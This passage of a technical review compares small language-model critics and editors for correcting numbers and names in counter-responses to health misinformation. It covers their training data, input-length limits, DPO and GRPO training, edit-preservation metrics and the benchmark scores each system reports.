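4. Find further documents about the same statement with a search engine, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph, and keep them if the large model's verdict still agrees with the human one.
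5. Fine-tune Llama3-8B-chat to write the critique and the label.

About 77 percent of the examples received a critique. Xie and colleagues checked 45 of the critiques by hand and found 43 accurate. On LLM-AggreFact, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.4. Training on human verdicts alone raised this to 71.8, adding critiques raised it to 73.7, and adding the extra documents raised it to 74.7. The model that wrote the critiques scored 72.6, so filtering against human labels let the trained model outperform it.

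The critiques therefore seem to add about two points, though some of that gain may come from the filter. Xie and colleagues suspect that the filter removed examples with wrong human labels, which would help even a checker that writes no critiques.

*ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a much larger effect. The checker is a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma3, stored at 4 bits per parameter to save memory. It writes a short rationale and then "yes" or "no". GPT-4o-mini wrote rationales for the 30,400 claims in LLM-AggreFact's development set, and Rao and colleagues kept the 24,100 for which its verdict matched the human label. They trained the checker for one epoch with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. ThinknCheck scored 78.1 on the test set, compared with 57.5 for an otherwise identical model trained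 to give only the verdict.

The verdict-only model's training probably failed for some reason other than the missing rationales, so the 20-point gap doesn't measure what a rationale adds. The model barely improved on untrained Gemma3, which scored 55.7. More than three quarters of the claims in the benchmark are supported, and a model that learns to answer "yes" almost every time scores close to 50. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the verdict-only model scored 21.7, far worse than guessing, which suggests a fault such as answers in the wrong format. Small models can learn to give verdicts without rationales. MiniCheck-FT5, a version of the MiniCheck fact-checker built on a later edition of T5-large, writes no explanation and scores 75.0 in Ye and colleagues' comparison.

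That last figure also shows that a model of T5-large's size and design can still compete with newer ones at judging whether a document supports a claim. If MisMitiFact's critics do badly, the age of their base model is probably not the main reason.

Writing a rationale first probably helps modestly, and longer rationales are not always better. Rao and colleagues sorted ThinknCheck's answers by rationale length and found that accuracy was highest for medium-length rationales. With short rationales, the model tended to accept claims too easily, often because the wording matched the document, and with long ones it tended to reject too many. Harder claims also get longer rationales, so length may not be the cause. Ye and colleagues found that letting their 4-billion-parameter model reason freely lowered its score on FacTax-Benchmark from 73.0 to 69.0 and used almost ten times as many tokens as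 guided reasoning.

A simple compromise for MisMitiFact would be to begin each critique with the evidence sentence that contains the right value, followed by the usual template. A program could find that sentence without a larger model, because the swapping procedure starts from the original value. The critic would then have to locate the relevant passage before deciding whether the draft is wrong. If a value occurs in several sentences, the program would need a rule for choosing one. None of these studies has tried the idea.

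### Fitting the evidence into the input

T5's developers pretrained it on sequences of 512 tokens. The evidence alone averages 1,147 tokens in PUBHEALTH and 1,547 in the vaccine dataset, and the critic also needs the claim and the draft. Xu and colleagues don't explain in the paper how they handled these long inputs. The page with their trained weights, *MisMitiFact Critique Models* (Xu, Zhang and Deng, 2025), lists the base model and refers readers to a separate code repository for preprocessing and inference. Anyone reusing the critics should first check the maximum input length in that repository.

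The critics may receive all the evidence in a typical example. T5 represents the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions, so it can accept inputs longer than those it trained on, and an RTX 3090 probably has enough memory to fine-tune it on 1,600 tokens if each batch is small. The five epochs of fine-tuning would then include some training on longer inputs.

The other possibility is that the software cuts the input at 512 tokens, a common default in training scripts. After an average claim and explanation, that leaves room for about 456 tokens of evidence in PUBHEALTH, or 40 percent of the evidence, and 422 in the vaccine dataset, or 27 percent. If the right number is equally likely to be anywhere in the evidence, the critic has to output a number that was cut from its input in about 60 percent of the PUBHEALTH examples. It can lower its loss on those examples only by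 guessing, so training teaches it to guess. If the draft came after the evidence in the input, the cut would remove the draft, and training could hardly work.

The critics' good accuracy scores on numbers are some evidence against the worst version of this problem. A milder version is still possible, because a critic that approves most drafts can score well when most of the numbers are right.

If a critique model has a short input limit, its builder can choose which evidence to include. FenCE's pipeline splits the long web pages its search tools return into chunks, ranks the chunks by similarity to the claim, and gives the evaluator the top five. A critic that checks numbers could use a simpler filter that drops sentences without numbers. PUBHEALTH evidence contains about one number for every 50 tokens, so if sentences average 25 tokens, at least half of them contain no number. The filter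 would have to keep any sentence that a later one depends on, such as one that explains who "those people" are.

The input limit is less of a problem for newer small models such as Gemma3 1B, which accepts 32,000 tokens. But neither Rao and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues tested their checkers on documents as long as MisMitiFact's. Source documents average 395 tokens in FacTax-Benchmark and 559 in LLM-AggreFact, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their inputs were relatively short. Ye and colleagues divided each dataset into four groups by document length and found that the longest group was not consistently the hardest. That is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the checkers would work at 1,500 tokens.

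### Training a critic on its own mistakes

Xu and colleagues stop after fine-tuning, while Ye and colleagues add a stage in which the model learns from errors it still makes. Their teacher, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, follows a procedure modelled on how students answer true-or-false reading questions. It checks that the document mentions the subject and object of the fact, and that it supports their descriptions and the relation between them. If anything is still unresolved, the teacher checks whether it follows from the document. For example, if a text explains that ice can turn into water and water into vapour, and vice versa, the teacher can infer in this last step that vapour can turn into ice, even though the text never mentions it.

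A language model alters many of the facts, for example by changing the subject or negating the verb, and the teacher writes a rationale and a verdict for each. The student, Qwen3-0.6B, first learns to imitate 32,461 of these answers. Ye and colleagues then select the examples that the student still gets wrong and the teacher gets right, and train on them with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). Each training item consists of an input *x*, the teacher's answer *y*⁺ and the student's wrong answer *y*⁻. In its standard form, the method minimises

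L = − log σ( β [ s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) ] ), where s(y) = log ( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π is the student's probability for an answer, π₀ is its probability before this stage, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in the student's probabilities. The loss falls as the right answer gains probability relative to the wrong one. Plain fine-tuning only makes right answers more probable and doesn't train the model on its own wrong ones.

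The student's balanced accuracy rose at each stage:

| | FacTax-Benchmark | LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.6 | 56.3 |
| After imitating the teacher | 67.2 | 71.3 |
| After DPO on its own mistakes | 72.6 | 73.6 |
| Teacher | 78.0 | 76.3 |

(For the second stage on FacTax-Benchmark, the main results table in the paper prints 64.8, but the nine scores behind it average 67.2, the figure given elsewhere in the paper.)

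Rao and colleagues got worse results with GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers and training favours those that earn a higher reward. They rewarded answers for the right format and the right verdict. Applying GRPO to a fine-tuned model gave a score of 74.2, compared with 78.1 for fine-tuning on rationales alone. The model had drifted towards accepting any claim that reused the document's wording. The run lasted only 400 steps and used a crude reward, so it doesn't establish how well GRPO can work. But the same shortcut would be very harmful in MisMitiFact's number and entity critics, because every wrong value in their training data is copied from the evidence.

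DPO fits MisMitiFact's data well because the correct critique for every example is already known, so no teacher model is needed. A builder could run the trained number critic over its training set and collect the failures. If the critic flags an error in an unaltered explanation, "The numbers are correct" becomes the preferred answer and the false alarm becomes the rejected one. If it finds a real error but picks the wrong replacement, the preferred and rejected critiques differ only in that number, so training focuses on the choice the critic got wrong.

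Ye and colleagues' results also suggest that the student may do worse on new subject matter. When they left out the training examples derived from LLM-AggreFact, its score on that benchmark after the first stage fell from 71.3 to 62.1. Xu and colleagues train and test their critics on the same two health collections, so there is no evidence that the critics would work on contracts or election claims.

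### Which checkers propose a correction

The next table compares the four recipes. Their LLM-AggreFact scores are only roughly comparable because FenCE's average covers ten of the benchmark's datasets and the Qwen3 student's covers eleven. ThinknCheck and the Qwen3 student also trained on material from the benchmark's development set, which helps their scores on its test set.

| | MisMitiFact | FenCE | ThinknCheck | Qwen3 student |
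|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | T5-large, three copies | Llama3-8B-chat | Gemma3 1B, 4-bit | Qwen3-0.6B, two copies |
| Source of the target text | templates; Gemini for topic | Llama3-70B-chat, filtered by human labels | GPT-4o-mini, filtered by human labels | 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 |
| Training | fine-tuning | fine-tuning | fine-tuning with LoRA | fine-tuning, then DPO |
| Output | wrong value and replacement | critique and one of three labels | rationale and yes or no | rationale and true or false for each fact |
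| Proposes a correction | yes, for numbers and entities | sometimes, in the critique | no | no |
| LLM-AggreFact | not reported | 74.7 | 78.1 | 73.6 |

FenCE's critiques may give the right value, as with Boseman's year of birth, but the training doesn't require this. Xie and colleagues mainly use the critiques to build training data for a generator. The generator uses them to revise its own answers, deletes false statements on subjects it knows little about, and then trains on the improved versions. This raised the share of correct facts in Llama3-8B-chat's biographies from 51 to 65 percent, without a critic running when the model is in use.

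A rationale from ThinknCheck or the Qwen3 student may also quote the passage that contradicts a claim, and a generator could work out the correction from it. But the benchmarks score only the verdict, so the 78.1 score doesn't measure how often the rationale points to the right replacement.

### What to keep and what to change in 2026

The planted errors are the part of the T5 recipe most worth keeping, because each one comes with its exact correction. The two newest checkers aren't trained to supply a correction, though a weak generator benefits from receiving one. The model size is also fine, since models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters remain competitive at judging claims.

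Input length needs attention first, because better data or training can't help a critic that never receives the relevant sentence. The simplest solution is to start from Qwen3-0.6B or Gemma3 1B, though a builder should still test on evidence of realistic length. Next, the critic needs a way to report that the evidence gives no figure, similar to FenCE's "unverified". Training examples for this are easy to make by inserting numbers and names from unrelated articles, and the generator can respond by deleting the statement. After that, having the critic quote the evidence before its verdict and running a round of DPO on its own mistakes both take little enough effort to try.

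A critique model should probably leave arithmetic to ordinary code. ThinknCheck scored 52.2 percent on claims that required school arithmetic, where guessing gives 50, and a version trained with 398 additional arithmetic examples reached only 61.0. If a draft states that a figure is 16 times too high, the critic would pick out the two numbers and the code would divide them.

Combining the two kinds of checker may also make sense. A verdict-only model could screen each statement in the draft and pass only those that failed to the correction critic. Wadhwa and colleagues' small critics improved when MiniCheck took over detection in this way. The correction critic could then be trained mostly on texts with errors, as MisMitiFact's critics already are, and its resulting tendency to report errors would do much less harm.

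## Revising the text from the critiques

After the critics check a draft, the generator must use their critiques to improve it. In the homelessness example, the draft wrongly gives the share of men among all homeless people as 66 percent. The number critic outputs "66 is not correct, the correct number is 57", and the entity and topic critics flag no errors.

### The draft and the revision

Xu and colleagues print both versions, which differ in more than the number:

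| Draft | Revision | Did a critique ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| "with 66% being men" | "57% of the total count of people experiencing homelessness are males" | yes |
| no mention of women | "with 80% being women" added to the description of the claim | no |
| "in Australia on census night" describes the people sleeping rough | the same phrase describes all homeless people | no |
| "experienced homelessness" | "did experience homelessness" | no |
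| full stop before "However" | comma before "However" | no |

The generator replaced the number as requested. It also named the group, using wording close to that of the evidence, so a reader can't attach the 57 percent to the wrong people.

The added phrase about women is an improvement because it mentions the claim's false figure of 80 percent, which a full refutation has to address. But Dr Ananda-Rajah was talking about people sleeping rough, so the relevant figure is the 66 percent of them who are male. The draft included that figure but applied it to the wrong group, and the correction removed it. The revision therefore calls the 80 percent inaccurate and then gives a figure for a different group. Neither version mentions the claim about children.

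The evidence connects census night only with the count of children. The draft applied the phrase to everyone sleeping rough, and the revision goes beyond the evidence in a different way. This is probably harmless, but the critics don't check the revision, so a more serious change of the same kind would go straight into the published reply.

### What the generator has to do

The generator first has to find the text the critique refers to, which is easy here because 66 occurs once. It is harder when other words depend on the number. If the draft had said "66 percent, or two in three", the generator would have to change both expressions, although the critique mentions only one.

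The generator also has to determine whether the critique is right. Suppose the number critic had objected to the 122,000 in the draft's opening sentence and proposed 7,636. Applying this correction would produce a sentence saying that the claim of 7,636 people sleeping rough is inaccurate, which denies the true figure. The generator can reject such a critique because it has the evidence in its input. Whether it does depends on its ability and on the prompt, since an instruction to apply every correction makes rejection less likely.

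Finally, the revising model has to leave everything else unchanged. This is difficult for a language model because it rewrites the whole text token by token, and may change something correct in any sentence it reproduces.

### Which model needs to be large

MisMitiFact drafts and revises text with a model about nine times the size of each critic when LLaMA-2 is the generator. In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) tested how much model size matters at each stage. They used separate models as generator, critic and *refiner* (the model that revises), and varied the size of one while keeping the other two at the largest size. The Qwen3 models ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the Gemma 3 models from 1 to 27 billion.

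The table gives the difference between the best and worst final score as each model's size varied, with Qwen3 first and Gemma 3 second:

| Task | Generator | Critic | Refiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a day of meetings | 16.0 / 24.0 | 9.0 / 8.0 | 32.0 / 34.0 |
| Summarising news articles | 10.0 / 25.1 | 8.0 / 6.3 | 23.4 / 16.8 |
| Solving logic puzzles | 8.7 / 27.6 | 3.9 / 5.8 | 13.4 / 17.5 |
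| Making programs faster | 28.0 / 37.5 | 4.0 / 5.0 | 50.0 / 17.0 |
| Filling in a missing sentence of a story | 2.8 / 2.5 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 5.6 / 4.4 |

The critic's size mattered least in every row, often by a wide margin. Whether the generator's or the refiner's size mattered most depended on the model family and the task.

None of these tasks is factual correction. News summarisation is the closest, but Yang and colleagues scored summaries by how many sentences of a reference summary they covered, so adding a false statement would not lower the score. This is also the task where the Qwen3 critic's size mattered most nearly as much as the generator's, with scores varying by 8 points across critic sizes and 10 across generator sizes. The general result supports small critics, but I wouldn't rely on it heavily for checking facts.

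Yang and colleagues also graded a sample of critiques by hand. On the logic puzzles, 64 percent of the smallest critic's critiques were free of misleading advice, compared with 70 percent for the largest. The large critic differed mainly in finding more errors. In one meeting plan, both critics noticed that a meeting was too short, but only the large one noticed that another began before the person was available. The refiner often did not use the extra information. Still, on the four tasks scored in percentages, adding the 0.6-billion-parameter critic improved the average result by 4.6 to 11.1 points over a refiner that revised without any critique.

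Small refiners sometimes made drafts worse. With the largest Qwen3 model as generator and critic, 12 of the 30 combinations of task and refiner size ended with a lower score than the original draft, all with refiners of 8 billion parameters or fewer. Yang and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the smallest refiner had made a draft worse. In 41 of them, the refiner changed correct parts of the draft while trying to apply a critique that was not misleading. In the other 9, it followed bad advice that the largest refiner ignored.

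MisMitiFact's generator, LLaMA-2, has 6.7 billion parameters, which is within the size range where refiners made drafts worse. But those refiners were revising drafts by a much stronger model, whereas LLaMA-2 revises its own. A closer comparison is the set-up in which an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the drafts and critiques. There, only refiners with 4 billion parameters or fewer lowered the scores. This is fairly reassuring for MisMitiFact, although LLaMA-2 is older and probably less capable than a Qwen3 model of the same size.

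The critic's accuracy may matter more in MisMitiFact than these experiments suggest, because a number critique contains the replacement, and a weak generator may copy it even if it is wrong. When a critique points out that a meeting is too short, the refiner still has to work out a new plan.

### Better critiques without better revisions

A more accurate critic doesn't necessarily lead to better revisions. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, found a striking example in competition mathematics. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 10,000 critiques written by a larger model, keeping only critiques with the right verdict. They then had the original Qwen2.5 model revise its answers to AIME 2025, a difficult American mathematics exam, using critiques from various critics:

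| Critic | Verdicts that were right (%) | Correct answers after revision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (first answers) | | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 without further training | 51.8 | 14.5 |
| Fine-tuned critic | 80.6 | 15.0 |

The fine-tuned critic was far better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the revised answers improved by only half a point. With a stronger reasoning model in both roles, fine-tuning raised the critic's accuracy from 71.5 to 78.9 percent, while the share of correct answers after revision fell from 52.1 to 51.4 percent. Tang and colleagues found that the fine-tuned critics often reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning. The critics' advice tended to be vague or to restate what the problem required.

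RefCritic is their remedy. It continues training the critic with GRPO, the reward-based method that Rao and colleagues also tried. The reward for one critique is

R = J + λ · (number of correct revisions) / m

where J is 1 if the critic's verdict is right and 0 otherwise, and m is the number of times the original model revises its answer using the critique, here 8. The second term counts only if the answer was wrong and the critic recognised this. The weight λ was 0 for the first 600 training steps, to save the cost of all those revisions, and 1 for the next 300.

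This raised the share of correct revised answers to 21.2 percent, but most of the improvement came from the reward for right verdicts. When Tang and colleagues continued with λ at 0, the share was 19.6 percent, so rewarding successful revisions added 1.6 points. It added 1.3 points on another year's AIME and 2.1 points on a set of olympiad problems. The critiques also grew from about 500 tokens to about 3,500, which would remove much of the reason for using a small critic.

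RefCritic and the experiments by Yang and colleagues both show that a critic can find more errors without improving the final text much. In mathematics, this is partly because the model can't solve the problem even after learning that its answer is wrong. MisMitiFact's generator has an easier task because the number or entity critique supplies the answer. The critique's fixed wording also prevents the vague advice that Tang and colleagues describe. The half-point gain is therefore a poor predictor of gains in factual correction, but it is a good reason to judge a critic by the revised texts.

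The reward would be easy to adapt. The generator could revise MisMitiFact's damaged explanations, and a program could check whether each revision restores the right value and keeps the other names and numbers. This would reward a critic for corrections the generator can make without changing the rest of the explanation.

### Letting the small model edit the text

The small model could also make the correction itself. It would receive the draft and the evidence and output the corrected text, with no critique and no second call to the generator. Chen, Pasupat and colleagues (2023), in *PURR*, built such an editor from T5-large, the same base model as MisMitiFact's critics. They made its training data as follows:

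1. Start with about 6,000 questions on varied topics and search the web for each.
2. Split the best pages into passages. A scoring model separates those that are highly relevant to the question from the rest.
3. Have GPT-3.5 summarise up to four relevant passages. The summary serves as the correct text.
4. Have GPT-3.5 damage the summary, following examples in the prompt of wrong dates, wrong names, exchanged roles and wrong quantities.
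5. Fine-tune T5-large to turn the damaged summary back into the original, given four passages. If there are fewer than four relevant passages, less relevant ones fill the gaps and teach the editor to ignore them.

The examples cost about 4 cents each and roughly 250 dollars in total. Their errors can be subtler than those made by swapping single values. One correct summary gives a football coach 23 years of experience in the American league, 12 as a coach and 11 as a player. The damaged version changes the total to 19 and the years as a player to 7. Because the numbers still add up, an editor has to check the evidence to notice the error.

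PURR handles long evidence with *fusion-in-decoder*. The encoder processes each passage separately, so the passages don't have to fit into one input, and the decoder uses all the results together when it writes. MisMitiFact's critics could use the same technique for evidence that exceeds 512 tokens.

### Attribution and preservation

An editor can make any text agree with the evidence by replacing it with a sentence copied from the evidence. Chen and colleagues therefore use two measures, which they take from earlier work on an editor called RARR. *Attribution* is the extent to which the evidence supports the text. A separate model estimates how likely it is that a sentence *s* follows from a passage *e*, written NLI(e, s). The attribution of a sentence is its score with the passage that supports it best:

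Attr(s) = maxₑ NLI(e, s)

The attribution of a whole text is the average over its sentences. *Preservation* compares the original text *x* with the edited text *y*:

Pres(x, y) = max(1 − Lev(x, y) / length(x), 0)

Lev is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn *x* into *y*. An unchanged text scores 1. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two:

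F1 = 2 · Attr · Pres / (Attr + Pres)

This mean is low whenever either part is low.

The homelessness draft is about 310 characters long. Replacing 66 with 57 would change two characters, for a preservation score of 0.99. The generator's actual revision requires around 145 character edits, so its preservation score is a little above 0.5. Moving the phrase about census night accounts for nearly 60 of those edits, because the formula counts both deleting the phrase and reinserting it.

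So preservation measures wording and is only a rough guide to meaning. The useful mention of the 80 percent lowers the score, while changing a correct 57 to 75 would barely affect it. Preserving wording also matters more for an article by a person, who wants an editor to respect their sentences, than for a machine's first draft. A revised counter-response has to keep the correct information and the refutation.

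### Why EFEC lost despite high attribution

Chen and colleagues compared PURR with two earlier editors. EFEC is a T5 model trained on a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, and it receives all the evidence in one input. RARR prompts PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to check the text against one passage of evidence at a time. If the passage contradicts the text, RARR prompts PaLM again to edit it. The editors corrected 150 texts by large language models for each of three collections: factual questions (Natural Questions), questions that require several steps of reasoning (StrategyQA) and conversations (QReCC).

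The row for unedited text below isn't in the study. It follows from the average attribution before editing and a preservation of 100.

| | Attribution, Natural Questions | Preservation, Natural Questions | Combined, Natural Questions | Combined, StrategyQA | Combined, QReCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited text | 44.7 | 100 | 61.8 | 54.2 | 31.1 |
| EFEC | 63.9 | 39.6 | 48.5 | 40.4 | 42.7 |
| RARR | 53.8 | 89.6 | 67.2 | 59.6 | 42.2 |
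| PURR | 59.8 | 91.0 | 72.2 | 62.3 | 47.7 |

EFEC achieved the highest attribution on all three collections, but it rewrote most of the text. On Natural Questions, its preservation score of 39.6 pulled its combined score well below that of unedited text. Someone who cared only about support from the evidence would still choose EFEC, so its ranking depends on how much one values preserving the original. On QReCC, where the evidence supported little of the original text, EFEC's combined score was slightly higher than RARR's.

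Chen and colleagues also sorted the edits on Natural Questions by type. They called an edit "huge" if preservation fell below 0.5, and "good" if attribution rose by more than 0.3 while preservation stayed above 0.7. EFEC made huge edits to most of the texts, while PURR almost never did. PURR also made more good edits than EFEC or RARR. RARR sometimes noticeably lowered the attribution of texts that had scored above 0.9 before editing, but PURR never did. By these definitions, MisMitiFact's revision of the homelessness draft is just short of huge, and it changes too much of the text to be good.

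PURR took about 2 seconds per text on a single graphics card, while RARR took about 40 seconds on dozens of Google's specialised chips. PURR's small model also beat PaLM, which is several hundred times larger. This was impressive in 2023 but is weaker evidence today, because PaLM dates from 2022 and a current large model would probably edit much better from a prompt. PURR still shows that 6,000 artificial examples were enough to teach T5-large to correct text with little unnecessary rewriting.

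Nobody has compared PURR with MisMitiFact directly. Xu and colleagues leave editors out of their study because they consider correcting summaries a simpler problem, with no claim to refute. Summaries do lack that refutation, but correcting numbers and names is much the same in both cases. Their data would allow a clean comparison between one T5 trained to write the critique for each damaged explanation and another trained to output the intact explanation.

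### FactCorrector and a newer direct editor

A more recent study, *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026), does compare the two approaches. Its system works from critiques, with large models in both roles. It splits an answer into single statements, searches the web for evidence on each, and estimates the probability that each is true from all the evidence that supports or contradicts it. Statements with a probability below 0.5 count as false, and those at exactly 0.5 as unverified. A language model then rewrites the answer using the false statements, the related evidence, and the unverified statements, which it should remove.

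The system then checks the new version and keeps it only if a larger share of its statements has support. MisMitiFact has no such check. Running the three critics again on the revision would add one with little extra compute, although their critiques would need some simple scoring.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also trained a direct editor with 5 billion parameters, which corrects an answer in a single call. They trained it on examples from a collection of about 17,500 answers that FactCorrector had corrected. The editor and FactCorrector then both corrected 200 answers from the same collection. The table shows the average relative gain in the share of supported statements, which is the change in the share divided by the average of the shares before and after correction.

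| Model that grades the result | FactCorrector | Direct editor |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Granite 4.0 small | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.36 | 0.08 |

FactCorrector did better with every grader, but the comparison favours it. It finds errors with the same method used to grade the results, and in each row the grading model also makes the corrections. The editor learned from FactCorrector's own corrections, so it had little chance of surpassing them. The editor's scores range from 0.08 to 0.25 although the editor is the same throughout, so much of that variation probably comes from the graders. On two other collections, the editor's gains were smaller but mostly zero or positive.

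Another experiment tested whether correctors preserve the meaning of true claims. It used 100 claims, each with one passage that supported it and one that contradicted it, and a separate language model judged whether the meaning had changed. With the four models in the table, FactCorrector kept the meaning in 60 to 87 percent of cases. When the same models corrected the claims without evidence, they kept it in only 17 to 37 percent. The contradictory passages make this test harder than MisMitiFact's situation, where the system treats all the evidence as reliable. Still, FactCorrector changed the meaning of at least one true claim in eight, so such a system should edit a claim only when there is good reason to think it is wrong. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues didn't report this test for the direct editor.

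Human annotators examined 30 of FactCorrector's corrections. The original answers contained on average 2.3 wrong statements and 4.4 correct ones. The system fixed 67.4 percent of the wrong statements but fully preserved only 60.9 percent of the correct ones, and lost 27.7 percent entirely. Per answer, it fixed roughly one and a half errors and lost more than one correct statement. The sample is small and the results varied a lot between answers, but this is a large loss. The share of supported statements doesn't reflect it, because an answer with fewer statements can still score perfectly. Character-based preservation wouldn't measure it properly either, so I'd want any test of MisMitiFact to count the correct statements that survive.

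### When to critique and when to edit

A direct editor makes most sense when the text only has to agree with the evidence and the errors are confined to a few words, as in many summaries and short factual answers. An editor can also correct more than single names and numbers. For example, PURR edited a text in which the United States had stopped printing two-dollar bills because vending machines wouldn't accept them. It replaced this reason with the one in the evidence, that most goods cost less than a dollar, and left the surrounding sentences unchanged. MisMitiFact's number and entity critics cannot specify such a correction.

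Critiques are a better choice than direct edits when the text must do more than agree with the evidence. A counter-response often repeats a false figure to deny it, and an editor trained to remove false figures may "correct" the quotation. A critique can make the same mistake, but a capable generator can recognise it and ignore the critique, whereas a direct edit changes the text immediately. The generator can also adjust the argument around a corrected number. However, a weak generator may do more harm in rewriting the text than the original error did.

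A simple program could apply many of MisMitiFact's number critiques without a generator or a trained editor. If the wrong value occurs once in the draft and isn't in the claim, and the replacement occurs in the evidence, the program can make the substitution. In the homelessness example, this would produce "with 57% being men" and change nothing else. The critic could still be wrong, but the program wouldn't introduce further errors. The generator would handle only the remaining cases.

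If all three critics approve a draft, the system should probably keep it. Xu and colleagues describe no such rule, while Tang and colleagues revise an answer only when the critic has judged it wrong. Skipping the revision would lose useful additions such as the mention of the 80 percent, but that addition was a matter of luck. A better way to get such additions would be a further critic that lists which of the claim's false statements the draft hasn't answered, here the shares of women and children, and gives the generator the figures for people sleeping rough.

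## Measuring whether the corrected text is better

Critiques are worthwhile only if the revised reply is better than the draft. Xu and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, to grade the quality of the finished counter-responses. MisMitiFact's responses score about as well as those from Self-Refine, in which the generator criticises its own draft. But Xu and colleagues don't grade the drafts, so the experiment can't show how much the critiques improve the text.

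### G-Eval and FActScore

The grades come from two published methods. G-Eval, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives a language model a text, a description of one quality and a rating scale. In the original version, the score is the average of the possible ratings *s*, weighted by the probability *p*(*s*) that the model assigns to each:

G-Eval = Σₛ s · p(s)

Xu and colleagues ask GPT-4o-mini to rate four qualities from 1 to 5: accuracy of numbers, accuracy of named entities, faithfulness to the evidence and refutation of the claim. They don't explain how they weight the ratings or convert them to a scale from 0 to 1. A refutation score of 0.716 means an average rating of 3.6 if they divide by 5, or 3.9 if they map 1 to 0 and 5 to 1.

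FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in the same year, splits a text into atomic facts and checks each one against a source, here the evidence. If the text contains *n* atomic facts and the source supports *k* of them, the standard implementation computes

FActScore = (k / n) · min(1, exp(1 − γ / n))

The second factor penalises short texts, and Xu and colleagues set γ to 10. A reply with ten supported facts scores 1, one with eight scores 0.78, and one with seven scores 0.65.

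This penalty matters for counter-responses because they are short. The revised reply about homelessness contains roughly eight atomic facts, so adding one more true statement would raise its maximum score by more than 0.1. Replies also often have to mention the false figure they deny. If GPT-4o-mini extracts "122,000 people are sleeping rough" from a sentence that calls this figure inaccurate, the evidence contradicts the extracted statement and the score falls.

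The overall score is the unweighted average of the four G-Eval scores and FActScore. Refutation therefore counts for a fifth of the total, so a reply that does not refute the claim can still score well, even though it fails the task as Xu and colleagues define it.

### How reliable the judge is

Liu and colleagues compared G-Eval's ratings of summaries with human ratings. With GPT-4 as the judge, a much larger model than GPT-4o-mini, they found a rank correlation of 0.514, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also warned that such judges may favour text written by language models over text written by people. That bias should matter less here, since all the competing replies come from language models.

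The size of a measured gain can also depend on the judge. For example, the gain from Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' direct editor varied about threefold depending on which model graded it. Xu and colleagues use only one judge.

*Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Evidence-Based Counterspeech Against Health Misinformation* (Anik, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results on a closely related task, in which a language model graded replies to false health posts from Reddit. Three annotators rated 100 of the replies for factual accuracy and informativeness, also from 1 to 5. Their ratings varied at first, so they discussed the differences and agreed on final labels. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was at least 0.69 between these labels and the model's grades for factual accuracy, and at least 0.65 for informativeness.

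So a language model can grade this sort of text roughly as people do, but it may not detect a difference of one or two hundredths between two systems, and most of the differences below are that small.

### The scores

Besides Self-Refine, the most informative comparison is with MisinfoCorrect, a 2023 system by He and colleagues that writes polite, fluent refutations. The original version receives no evidence, so Xu and colleagues also test a version with evidence. MisinfoCorrect doesn't critique or revise its replies. All the systems use the same two generators.

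| Dataset, generator | System | Numbers | Entities | Faithfulness | Refutation | FActScore | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUBHEALTH, Vicuna-1.5 | MisMitiFact | 0.987 | 0.873 | 0.881 | 0.716 | 0.733 | 0.838 |
| | Self-Refine | 0.822 | 0.861 | 0.835 | 0.652 | 0.752 | 0.784 |
| | MisinfoCorrect with evidence | 0.908 | 0.920 | 0.890 | 0.777 | 0.727 | 0.844 |
| PUBHEALTH, LLaMA-2 | MisMitiFact | 0.889 | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.711 | 0.705 | 0.810 |
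| | Self-Refine | 0.917 | 0.854 | 0.871 | 0.751 | 0.744 | 0.827 |
| | MisinfoCorrect with evidence | 0.889 | 0.862 | 0.854 | 0.781 | 0.679 | 0.813 |
| COVID-19 vaccines, Vicuna-1.5 | MisMitiFact | 0.987 | 0.911 | 0.840 | 0.690 | 0.771 | 0.840 |
| | Self-Refine | 0.975 | 0.880 | 0.789 | 0.678 | 0.777 | 0.828 |
| | MisinfoCorrect with evidence | 0.983 | 0.862 | 0.814 | 0.763 | 0.729 | 0.830 |
| COVID-19 vaccines, LLaMA-2 | MisMitiFact | 0.933 | 0.869 | 0.815 | 0.717 | 0.686 | 0.804 |
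| | Self-Refine | 0.964 | 0.863 | 0.774 | 0.731 | 0.697 | 0.806 |
| | MisinfoCorrect with evidence | 0.964 | 0.829 | 0.743 | 0.727 | 0.490 | 0.751 |

MisMitiFact's overall score minus Self-Refine's is +0.054, −0.017, +0.012 and −0.002, in the order of the table. The third difference should probably be +0.020, because the paper gives Self-Refine's overall score as 0.828, but the five scores printed for it average 0.820. The two systems nearly tie on this measure, apart from one larger difference in MisMitiFact's favour.

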